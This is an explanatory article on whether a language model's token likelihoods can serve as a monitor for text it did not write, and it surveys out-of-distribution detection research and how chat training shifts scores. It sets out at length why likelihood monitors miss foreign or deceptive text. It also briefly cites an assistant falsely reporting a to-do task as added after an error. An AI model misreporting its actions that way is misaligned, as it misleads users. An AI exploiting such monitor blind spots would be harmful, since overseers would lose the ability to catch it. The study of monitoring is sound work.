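# Can a model's likelihoods judge text it did not write?

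## Likelihood scores and the jobs a monitor might give them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. A chatbot writes by picking a token using those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model can also give probabilities for text that somebody else wrote, such as a newspaper article, a student's essay or another model's answer. The probability it gives each token in that text measures how predictable the token was to the model.

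A company that runs a chatbot may want a monitor, a second system that reads the chatbot's inputs or outputs and flags some of them for action. The monitor might do this using only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text. Whether this works depends on whether those probabilities keep their meaning when the model that computes them (the scoring model) differs from the model or person that wrote the text (the writer), as it usually does in monitoring.

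### Scoring a text without writing one

The last layer of the network produces a real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

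To write, the program must choose one of these words, add it, and run the network again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 runs, one after another. To score a text, the program gives the network the whole text and, at each position, looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the text continues with "your", the program records 0.15, even though "all" had a higher probability, and "your" becomes part of the context for the next position. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same practice in training, where it is called teacher forcing and the network always receives the true preceding tokens instead of its own guesses.

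A model can score an entire text in a single run, called a forward pass. Its calculations at one position do not depend on its predictions at earlier ones, so the hardware can process all positions at once as large matrix multiplications, as the textbook's chapter *Transformers* explains. A mask stops later tokens from influencing earlier positions, because otherwise the network could see the token it has to predict. The first token gets no score unless a prompt or a start marker precedes it. When the text is an answer to a question, the question normally serves as context and only the answer's tokens count towards the score.

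### The basic measures

Write $w_i$ for the $i$-th token of a text and $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ for the probability that the scoring model gives it, given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers. Products of hundreds of fractions are tiny and awkward, so people add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(w_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

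The surprisal of a single token is its negative log-probability, $-\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" has low surprisal and "Tokyo" has high surprisal. Katz uses "surprise" only in its information-theoretic sense and makes no claim about feelings in the model.

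Every extra token pushes the log-likelihood down, so a long text gets a worse total than a short one just for being long. Perplexity removes that effect by averaging. It is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Take a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. With logarithms to base 2, which give surprisal in bits, the three surprisals are 1, 2 and 6.64. They add up to 9.64 bits, so the log-likelihood is −9.64 and the mean surprisal is 3.21 bits. The perplexity is 2 to the power 3.21, or about 9.3. Loosely, the text was as hard to predict as a series of draws from nine or so equally likely options. (Natural logarithms give different surprisals, in units called nats, but the same perplexity, provided the exponential uses the same base.)

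The token with probability 0.01 accounts for more than two thirds of the total negative log-likelihood. If its probability were 0.5, the perplexity would drop to 2.5. In a long text, averaging dilutes the effect of one unlikely token. If the same three tokens appeared among 97 others that each had probability 0.5, the perplexity of the whole would be 2.09, against 2.00 for a text in which every token has probability 0.5. So one wrong date in a page of fluent prose may hardly change the page's perplexity, and a monitor that uses only the average can easily miss it.

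Entropy is the average surprisal of a source's text under the source's own probabilities, and it measures how varied that text is. At a single position the calculation weights the surprisal of each candidate token $v$ by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid w_{<i}) \log p(v \mid w_{<i})$$

For the four-word vocabulary above, the entropy is about 1.75 bits, a little under the 2 bits that four equally likely words would give. Entropy describes the spread of the probabilities before the next word is known, so it is the same whichever word appears. Surprisal depends on the word that appears, and is 1.2 bits for "all" and 3.6 bits for "that".

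These formulas leave out practical choices that affect the score. A model can read only so many tokens at once, so a long document has to be split into pieces, and tokens near the start of a piece have little context. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used software for running language models, gives an example using a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that reads 1,024 tokens at a time. The model's perplexity on a standard test text is 19.44 when the text is cut into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlap by half. Perplexities are also hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens.

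### What an overseer might want to know

Someone who puts a likelihood score into a monitor is probably after the answer to one of these questions:

- Did a machine write this text?
- Is what it states correct?
- Is it unlike anything seen before?
- Is it harmful or deceptive?

The score measures only how well one particular model predicted these tokens in this context. Getting any of the four answers from it requires a further assumption, which is different for each answer.

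People who use likelihoods to detect machine text assume that models tend to choose words to which other models also assign high probability, so they treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. *VietBinoculars* (2025), a method for detecting machine-written Vietnamese, uses log-perplexity, which is the mean surprisal. When the goal is to check correctness, low probability is the warning sign instead. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. A second model reads the answer and assigns "1942" a low probability, which marks it as a likely error (the year was 1941). This works only if the second model has learned the right date, or at least has not learned the same wrong one.

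A likely statement is not guaranteed to be true. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the usual training methods produce predictable, coherent text but cannot enforce its truth. "We use only ten percent of our brains" is false, yet its last word is easy to predict because so many people have repeated the claim. Katz hedges the Paris example for a related reason. A model may have learned that Paris is the capital, or only that the word tends to follow such phrases in its training data, and the probability looks the same in both cases.

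A text can also be improbable but harmless. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "The asleep cat purred peacefully". English speakers avoid putting "asleep" before a noun, though the meaning is plain. Spelling matters too, because the model has to divide its probability between versions of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS".

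Of the four questions, whether a text is unfamiliar seems closest to what the score measures, although simple or repetitive text can have a high likelihood without being familiar. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) treats unfamiliarity separately from safety. It uses a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe, to judge safety, and other detectors, some based on perplexity, to find conversations unlike the training data. The test material includes conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are safe though unusual for a monitor trained on English.

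Of the properties a monitor might look for, harm and deception are the least directly related to what a likelihood score measures. In one example from Feng and colleagues, an assistant tries to add "buy groceries" to a user's to-do list, the software returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the task "has been added successfully". That sentence is very ordinary on its own, and it is deceptive because of the error message just before it. Surprisal would expose the deception only if the scoring model, given the error message, assigned a much higher probability to an honest report than to the false one.

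### Whose text it is, and what the model learned from

Researchers often call a language model a policy because it supplies a rule for selecting the next token, as *RLHF and IIA* (2023) explains. Text is on-policy for the model that generated it and off-policy for any other model, so one model's answer is off-policy when another model scores it. Human writing is off-policy for every model.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" are common in work on training. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, contrasts training a model on its own samples with training it to imitate outputs from an outside source. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) applies the distinction to reading by comparing a model's next-token entropy on its own responses with its entropy on other models' responses.

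*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) applies it to evaluation. An evaluator can measure a model's average loss on the model's own answers or on a fixed collection of answers to the same prompts. The two averages differ by at most twice the largest possible loss times the total variation distance between the two sources of answers (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of answers). If the sources are close, either average is a good estimate of the other. If they are far apart, the bound allows almost any difference.

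Distribution shift is separate from the question of whether the model wrote the text. It is a difference between the data developers used to train or calibrate a system and the data the system later receives. Text unlike the earlier data is out-of-distribution. A model's reply to a bizarre prompt may be out-of-distribution even though it is on-policy. A routine email from a person is off-policy, but it may closely resemble millions of training examples.

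Base models and chat models are trained on different data. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. A base model goes through only the first, pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A chat model also goes through instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions with suitable responses, and then preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses with the better one marked, usually by a person. Both models assign a probability to every token. The base model's probabilities estimate how text in general continues, while the chat model's lean towards what a well-behaved assistant would write, so the two can score the same passage differently.

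### Measuring whether a monitor works

A monitor needs a threshold to turn scores into flags. Google's tutorials for developers define two rates that depend on the threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose 10 conversations in 10,000 are bad, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 and raises about 100 false alarms. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when bad cases are rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time in this example.

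Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. Google's *Classification* explains it as the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the ranking is informative but reversed, as it would be if someone treated high perplexity as a sign of machine text when low perplexity was the real sign. A detector with a good AUROC can still do poorly at the strict thresholds that a busy service needs, so Feng and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations and then measure recall.

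### Why a cheap score is attractive

The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read and judge everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the one it monitors. Such a monitor can hold back an output until it has checked it, but *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that frequent checks add delay as well as expense.

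A probe costs far less. It is a small classifier that developers train on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes on its way to a prediction. In the simplest version, which Kramár and colleagues write out, the probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ at each token by a learned set of weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

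A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. But developers need access to the model's internals and labelled examples of good and bad text to train the probe. Probes also often lose accuracy on kinds of text that their training examples did not cover.

An overseer may have neither the labels nor access to the activations. Labels exist for failures that someone has already seen and collected, but Feng and colleagues worry about failures that no developer foresaw. A company that buys a model's answers from another company generally receives the text without the activations, and human-written text has none. To compute a likelihood score, the overseer needs only the text, preferably with its prompt, and a scoring model whose token probabilities the overseer can read.

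The pass through the scoring model still takes compute, and more for a larger model. Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods in which a model must write further text use ten to a hundred times as much compute per query. They propose scoring every answer with a single pass and sending the suspicious ones to a human reviewer or to a model that writes out a judgement. Kramár and colleagues arrange probes in a similar way, using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the doubtful ones. An overseer without labels or activations could use a likelihood score instead of the probe, if the score ranks texts well enough to pick out those that need further review.

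## What a likelihood score measures on text from another source

Even an excellent scoring model can rank texts badly, because the average score it gives a writer's text depends both on how much the writer's habits differ from the model's and on how varied the text is. An overseer looking for unfamiliar text wants to measure only the difference in habits, but the score combines the two.

### Splitting the average score

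Call the scoring model P and the writer Q. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that Q writes the text $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that P gives it. Averaged over everything Q might write, the log-likelihood is the sum of $q(x)\log p(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ inside the logarithm splits it in two:

$$\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) \;=\; -\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;+\; \sum_x q(x)\log q(x) \;=\; -\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) - H(Q)$$

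The mean surprisal of a writer's text under a model is the writer's entropy, $H(Q)$, plus the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$. The KL divergence is the average extra surprisal from predicting Q's text with P's probabilities instead of Q's own. It is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q give every text the same probability.

It is a standard result that the expected negative log-likelihood of a writer's text under a model is the sum of a KL term and an entropy term. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses it to explain why likelihoods do poorly at detecting unfamiliar data, and the paper's version covers discrete data such as text. The KL term measures how much the writer's distribution over text differs from the model's. The entropy term depends only on the writer.

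We can't tell from the score alone how much comes from the source's entropy and how much from the KL divergence. A mean surprisal of 3 bits per token could come from a model scoring its own text with an entropy of 3 bits, or from another source with an entropy of 1 bit and a KL divergence of 2 bits. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) raises the same problem about training, because without knowing the entropy of the training data, nobody can check that the KL divergence between the data and the model has come close to zero.

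An overseer who can read the writer's own token probabilities can separate the KL divergence from the writer's entropy. The writer's mean surprisal on its own text estimates $H(Q)$, and subtracting it from P's mean surprisal on the same text gives an estimate of the KL divergence. This method can't be used on human writing, or on text from a chatbot whose owner keeps its probabilities private.

### A language with two symbols

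Suppose a language has only the symbols A and B, and P gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 at every position, whatever came before. An A has a surprisal of 0.152 bits, and a B has a surprisal of 3.322 bits. We can compare P's own text with text from two other writers, one that writes only A and one that writes A 80% of the time. All figures are in bits per symbol.

| Writer | Entropy of the writer | KL divergence from P | Mean surprisal under P |
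|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| A 80% of the time | 0.722 | 0.064 | 0.786 |

The constant writer's KL divergence from P is more than twice the 80% writer's. Yet its text has lower average surprisal under P than P's own text does, because P sometimes writes a B and each B has high surprisal. A monitor that flags high surprisal would therefore flag the 80% writer and pass the constant one.

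In general, P gives text from Q a higher average log-likelihood than its own text whenever $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) + H(Q) < H(P)$. The constant writer meets this condition, since the left side is 0.152 and the right side is 0.469. A chatbot that always gives the same refusal might meet it too, if the scoring model assigns that refusal a high probability.

### House numbers that looked like good photographs

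Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this problem with images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes the likelihood of an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. They measured bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal divided by its number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, while the house numbers averaged 2.39, even though the model had not been trained on any.

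The whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not explain the gap. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing (1.83 for the digits and 2.96 for the clothing, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood). However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as one would hope. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 for the CIFAR-10 model.

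Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the result by saying that house numbers are plainer than photographs and so have lower entropy. That fits the flat colours and the one-way pattern. They inferred the difference in entropy from how the images look rather than measuring it, because entropy is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions.

Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal in PixelCNN. This matters more for text than the Glow result does, because PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, got 3.12 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 with such a model, 2.13 for house numbers and 3.33 for celebrity faces. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the reversal appeared for the house numbers but not for the faces.

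They then trained a restricted model that could use only pixels within three rows or columns of the pixel it was predicting. It did worse than the full model on CIFAR-10, at 3.25, but matched it on house numbers and was only 0.02 worse on faces. Almost everything the full model could predict about images from other datasets was therefore local texture, which images of all kinds share. Spelling and common grammar may well be the equivalent in text. If so, much of a text's likelihood comes from features that are little help in identifying who wrote it.

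### From averages to single texts

The identity is about averages, and a monitor usually has to decide about one text at a time. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem close part of this gap with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can land far from its mean. Pick a foreign text and a native one at random, and let $Z$ be the log-likelihood of the foreign text minus that of the native one. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $Z$ and $\sigma^2$ for its variance. If $\mu$ is positive, so that the ranking is backwards on average, then

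$$\Pr(Z > 0) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

The ranking is backwards for nearly every pair when the gap between the means is large compared with the spread of the scores, but the inequality guarantees nothing about the ranking when the gap is small.

In the two-symbol language, take $n$ symbols from the constant writer and $n$ from P. The mean gap is $0.317n$ bits and the variance is $0.904n$, all of it from P's text because the constant writer never varies. The ratio $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ works out at $9/n$. For texts of 10 symbols the inequality guarantees a wrong ranking in only 10% of pairs, and for 100 symbols in 91%. The true figures are higher, because the constant writer wins whenever P's text contains even one B. That happens 65% of the time with 10 symbols and over 99.99% of the time with 100. A longer text makes the mistake more certain, where one might have hoped for the opposite.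 (Real tokens depend on one another, so the spread can shrink more slowly than this.)

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a relative of PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its likelihoods could distinguish those images from images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.095, far below the 0.5 of guessing, because the model usually assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers.

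### Flagging scores that are too good

If text from another source can score too well, a monitor could flag unusually low surprisal as well as unusually high surprisal. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) builds a test on this idea. In information theory, a source's typical set contains the sequences whose surprisal per symbol is close to the source's entropy. Nearly all long sequences the source produces are in this set, but the single most probable sequence may not be. For example, the most probable 100-symbol text from P is all As, but P produces it only about once in 38,000 attempts, and most of its texts have around ten Bs.

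The test takes a batch of $M$ items, averages their surprisal, and flags the batch if the result is too far from the model's entropy $H(P)$ in either direction:

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H(P)\,\right| > \epsilon$$

In practice, the group used the average surprisal of the training data instead of the entropy. They drew many batches from held-out data and set the threshold $\epsilon$ to a value that about 1% of those batches exceeded.

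With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. A monitor often has only one text to test, though the tokens of a long text can partly serve as a batch. In the two-symbol language, the constant writer's text has an average surprisal under P that is 0.317 bits per symbol below P's entropy, and the 80% writer's is 0.317 bits above it, so a tight enough threshold on the distance from P's entropy flags both.

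The test fails when foreign items get ordinary scores. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same spread of likelihoods as the faces, so the test could not separate them. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of letter images, even with 25 images in each batch. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the identity allows this, because the foreign data can have a higher KL divergence and a lower entropy that add up to the usual total.

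The two-symbol language gives an extreme case. If we sort each text that P generates so that all the As come before all the Bs, the sorted text has the same likelihood as the original, because P's probabilities don't depend on the order of the symbols. No likelihood threshold can then tell sorted texts from originals better than guessing, although a person would spot the sorted texts at once.

A real language model uses the order of tokens, so it would probably give sorted text a very low likelihood. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, under a mild condition, any score computed from a single item does no better than chance at telling some foreign source from the familiar one, even if the model of the familiar source is perfect. They construct that foreign source by moving probability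 between items that have the same score. Whoever designs a monitor therefore has to decide which kinds of foreign text it should catch.

They also question whether a test for foreign data should rely on the typical set. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a long sequence of nothing but heads is outside the typical set, yet it is more probable than any one sequence with 75% heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. A test based on the new set would pass the all-heads sequence and flag the one it replaced, and the aim of finding foreign data gives no reason to prefer either set.

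### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio is the log-likelihood of a text under P minus its log-likelihood under a reference model R. For text from Q, the identity applies to both parts and the entropy cancels:

$$\big[-\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) - H(Q)\big] - \big[-\mathrm{KL}(Q,R) - H(Q)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(Q,R) - \mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$$

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this cancellation is why ratios had worked well in earlier experiments, such as those of Ren and colleagues. Ren's group treated each item as a background, which many sources share, plus a part specific to the training data. They trained a second model, the reference, on copies of the training examples with some values randomly altered. Altering 10% to 20% of the values worked well in most of their experiments. If both models predict the background equally well, the ratio leaves only the specific part. For distinguishing CIFAR-10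 images from images of house numbers, using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931.

The same group's work on DNA is a closer match to text, since DNA is a sequence of discrete letters. They trained a model on bacteria known before 2011 and tested whether it could recognize fragments from classes discovered after 2016 as foreign. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on how many of a fragment's letters were G or C. The ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, which is useful but far below the image result. The group also needed examples of foreign bacteria discovered between the two dates to tune the reference. People have since applied ratios to language models to flag unfamiliar text and to detect machine writing.

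The writer's entropy can still affect the ratio after it cancels in the formula, because $\mathrm{KL}(Q,R)$ also depends on the writer. Suppose R gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Every symbol then has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit under R, so the ratio is 1 minus the surprisal under P. The ratio averages 0.848 bits per symbol for the constant writer, 0.531 for P's own text and 0.214 for the 80% writer, which is the same wrong order as before. For this reference, $\mathrm{KL}(Q,R)$ equals $1 - H(Q)$, so it rises as the writer's entropy falls.

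Le Lan and Dinh (2020) observe in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a plain likelihood score is already a likelihood ratio, with a uniform distribution as the reference. Ranking texts of equal length by likelihood therefore amounts to comparing the model with a writer who picks tokens uniformly at random.

A different reference changes the ranking. If R gives A a probability of 0.99, the constant writer falls to −0.138, P's own text gets 0.208, and the 80% writer gets 0.554, well above P's text. No reference that ignores context can rank P's text first here, because the average ratio changes linearly with the share of Bs, and P's 10% lies between the constant writer's 0% and the other writer's 20%.

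By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio is the best possible test when a text must have come from either P or R and both models are exact. But the text a monitor checks often comes from neither. The 80% writer's score of 0.554 means that P predicts its text much better than R does, even though P wrote none of it.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use Bayes' rule to explain the difficulty. The chance that an item is foreign depends on how probable it is under a foreign source relative to the familiar one. A likelihood model gives only the probability under the familiar source, so someone still has to guess what the foreign sources are like.

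### Is the model at fault?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath explain the house numbers differently. They argue that nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce a house number, however many images were drawn from it. A perfect model would therefore give house numbers a probability of zero, and likelihood would separate the two collections without error. On this view, the fault lies in the trained models and not in the likelihood test. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of the argument. They agree that the KL divergence would be infinite if the model were perfect and the collections did not overlap, and that the measured likelihoods are nowhere near implying this.

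A very small error can make a model assign higher likelihood to foreign text than to familiar text. Suppose the familiar source picks evenly among a million items and a foreign source picks among 10,000 others. If the model wrongly gives the foreign items 1% of its probability, spread evenly, each of them gets a probability of one in a million. The familiar items share the remaining 99%, so each gets slightly less than any foreign item. Yet the model's mean surprisal on familiar items rises only from 13.816 to 13.826 nats. With 100 foreign items, the same result would take only 0.01% of the probability and a rise of 0.0001 nats. The usual check on held-out data could easily miss a rise that small.

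This example applies to text, since the items could be sentences. The softmax in a language model gives every possible token some probability, so the model always gives a little to strings that no person would write.

The claim that the sources do not overlap is harder to apply to text. Le Lan and Dinh doubt it even for images, because adding the slightest random noise to either collection would make the two overlap. The claim looks even weaker for a language model trained on a large part of the web, which contains boilerplate, lists and long runs of one character. The two-symbol example also has no modelling error, because P gives exact probabilities for its own text. Poor fit can therefore make the problem worse for text, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, likewise argue that a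 model can fail likelihood tests without being badly calibrated.

Where the sources overlap, a better model can be a worse detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath showed this by treating a trained Glow model as the true source, so they knew the true probabilities. They trained a second Glow model on 40,000 samples from the first and stopped early. The second model could distinguish celebrity faces from new samples of the first model with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true probabilities.

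Li and colleagues give a simpler example, in which familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign numbers follow one centred on 2. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar numbers perfectly, but it gives −2 the same likelihood as 2. If its centre moves far to the left, the model fits the familiar numbers terribly but detects foreign ones as well as possible, because larger numbers now get lower likelihoods. So a company that switches to a scoring model with lower perplexity may not have improved its monitor.

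### What changes when the data are discrete

Some of the explanations depend on how particular image models work. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) examines models such as Glow, which convert each image into numbers that are meant to follow a single bell curve. A single curve is a poor match for training images that fall into separate clusters. When a Glow trained on trousers and sneakers was given two bell curves instead of one, the negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, meaning the digits became much less likely under the model. An ordinary language model predicts tokens directly and has no such bell curve, so this fix does not apply to it.

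Le Lan and Dinh's main argument is about probability densities. For a continuous quantity a model gives a density, meaning probability per unit of length or volume, and this depends on the units. Suppose the sides of some squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every length has a density of 1. Now record the areas instead. A square with a side of 0.1 gets a density of 5, and one with a side of 1 gets 0.5, though the squares are the same as before. In general, a change of scale $z = f(x)$ divides the density by the amount of local stretching:

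$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can rank the data by density in almost any order. It can also make the density the same everywhere, in which case every item passes a typicality test. Knowing the true density exactly does not help, because the density still depends on the choice of scale. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the change of scale cancels, but one of the two must be chosen as a reference, and choosing it means guessing what anomalies look like.

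Texts have probabilities rather than densities, so renaming all the tokens or storing the text in another reversible format does not change each text's probability. Le Lan and Dinh say that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but they point to similar arbitrary choices, such as how a tokeniser divides words or whether different forms of a word count as the same. The choice of language is another, because a sentence and its translation are different strings and can have very different probabilities despite meaning the same thing.

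## How the scoring model's training and tokeniser change the score

A chat model's further training changes what its probabilities estimate, although its scores look like its base model's because the two usually share a tokeniser. A different tokeniser or presentation format can also change the score of the same text.

### What preference training adds

Preference training uses a reward, a number $r(x,y)$ that estimates how much people would like the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Developers adjust the model to raise the average reward minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence from the base model multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The exact solution to this problem is

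$$\log p_{\text{chat}}(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. The chat model's log-likelihood is therefore the base model's plus a bonus for text that people like. If two wordings are equally probable under the base model and the reward for one is higher by $3\beta$, the chat model gives that one about 20 times the probability. Real chat models only approximate this, since training has several stages and never reaches the exact optimum.

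*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects machine text by subtracting the base model's log-likelihood from the chat model's, which leaves the bonus. In a test on human writing and text from four older chatbots, the difference between a pair of small Llama 3.2 models had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.797 for the chat model's log-likelihood alone. The bonus seems to favour a style that chatbots from different companies share. It may also favour the scoring model's own family, because the AUROC rose to 0.994 on text from Llama 2. A pair of Gemma 2 models had an AUROC of only 0.866 on the four chatbots.

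### Llama 2 and OLMo before and after preference training

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictive ability models lose through preference training. They compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat models built from them. They tested the models on nine collections of text: Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news and papers published after the models were developed, a set of instructions with responses, and three sets of conversations with assistants. The chat models had higher perplexity on all nine, even the conversations, which are close to what they were trained to produce.

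The group then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, but the chat models still did worse. Ordinary further training did not easily restore the lost ability, though this doesn't show that the loss is permanent.

Li and colleagues found that the Llama 2 chat models also rank the possible next words less accurately than the base models. They used passages whose last word a reader can work out from the story, and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 in the base model to 10.0 in the chat model for the 7-billion-parameter version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Rescaling the probabilities could reduce exaggeration, but it would not change these ranks.

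The chat models also behaved very differently on their own output and on human text. When a chat model scored its own output, its most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models this average was well below 0.7 on both their own output and human text. On human text, the chat models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so they were not overconfident on all text.

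Li and colleagues used probes on the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The base model anticipated the chat model's text better than the chat model anticipated the base model's. This suggests that a chat model's output is roughly a subset of what its base model might write. But chat output is also less varied, which alone could explain the difference.

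### Whether newer models show the same pattern

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on Wikipedia articles, stories and code. Instruction tuning raised the mean surprisal of human text and lowered the entropy of the models' own text. Both changes were greater in larger Qwen2.5 models, but the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did not consistently follow that pattern.

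Replacing a base model with a chat model can reverse whether human text or the model's own text scores as more likely. The base models' entropy was higher than their mean surprisal on human text, so on average they gave human text a higher likelihood than their own. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy had fallen below the mean surprisal on human text, so human text became the less likely of the two.

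Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express entropy as a branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It is calculated as the exponential of the entropy per token. Chat training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning had even lower branching factors than ordinary chat models at every length compared. Instruction tuning caused most of the drop in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, while preference training caused most of it in the 13-billion-parameter version.

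A few words in a chatbot's style can narrow a base model's predictions too. Yang and colleagues had a large base model write answers and let a small chat model supply a word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then fell quickly. When a base model scores a chatbot's answer, it has the answer's opening as context, so it may give the rest a high probability for the same reason.

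Newer reasoning models go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) tracked perplexity during such training, using mathematics problems. As training went on, the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model fell. The base model's answers, including correct ones, rose in perplexity under the trained model.

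This is stronger evidence than the earlier probes because it measures likelihoods directly. The base model's original answers are fixed, so their entropy cannot change, and their perplexity must have risen because the trained model moved away from them. In the other direction, perplexity fell mainly because the trained model's answers became less varied, since their KL divergence from the base model started at zero and could not go lower.

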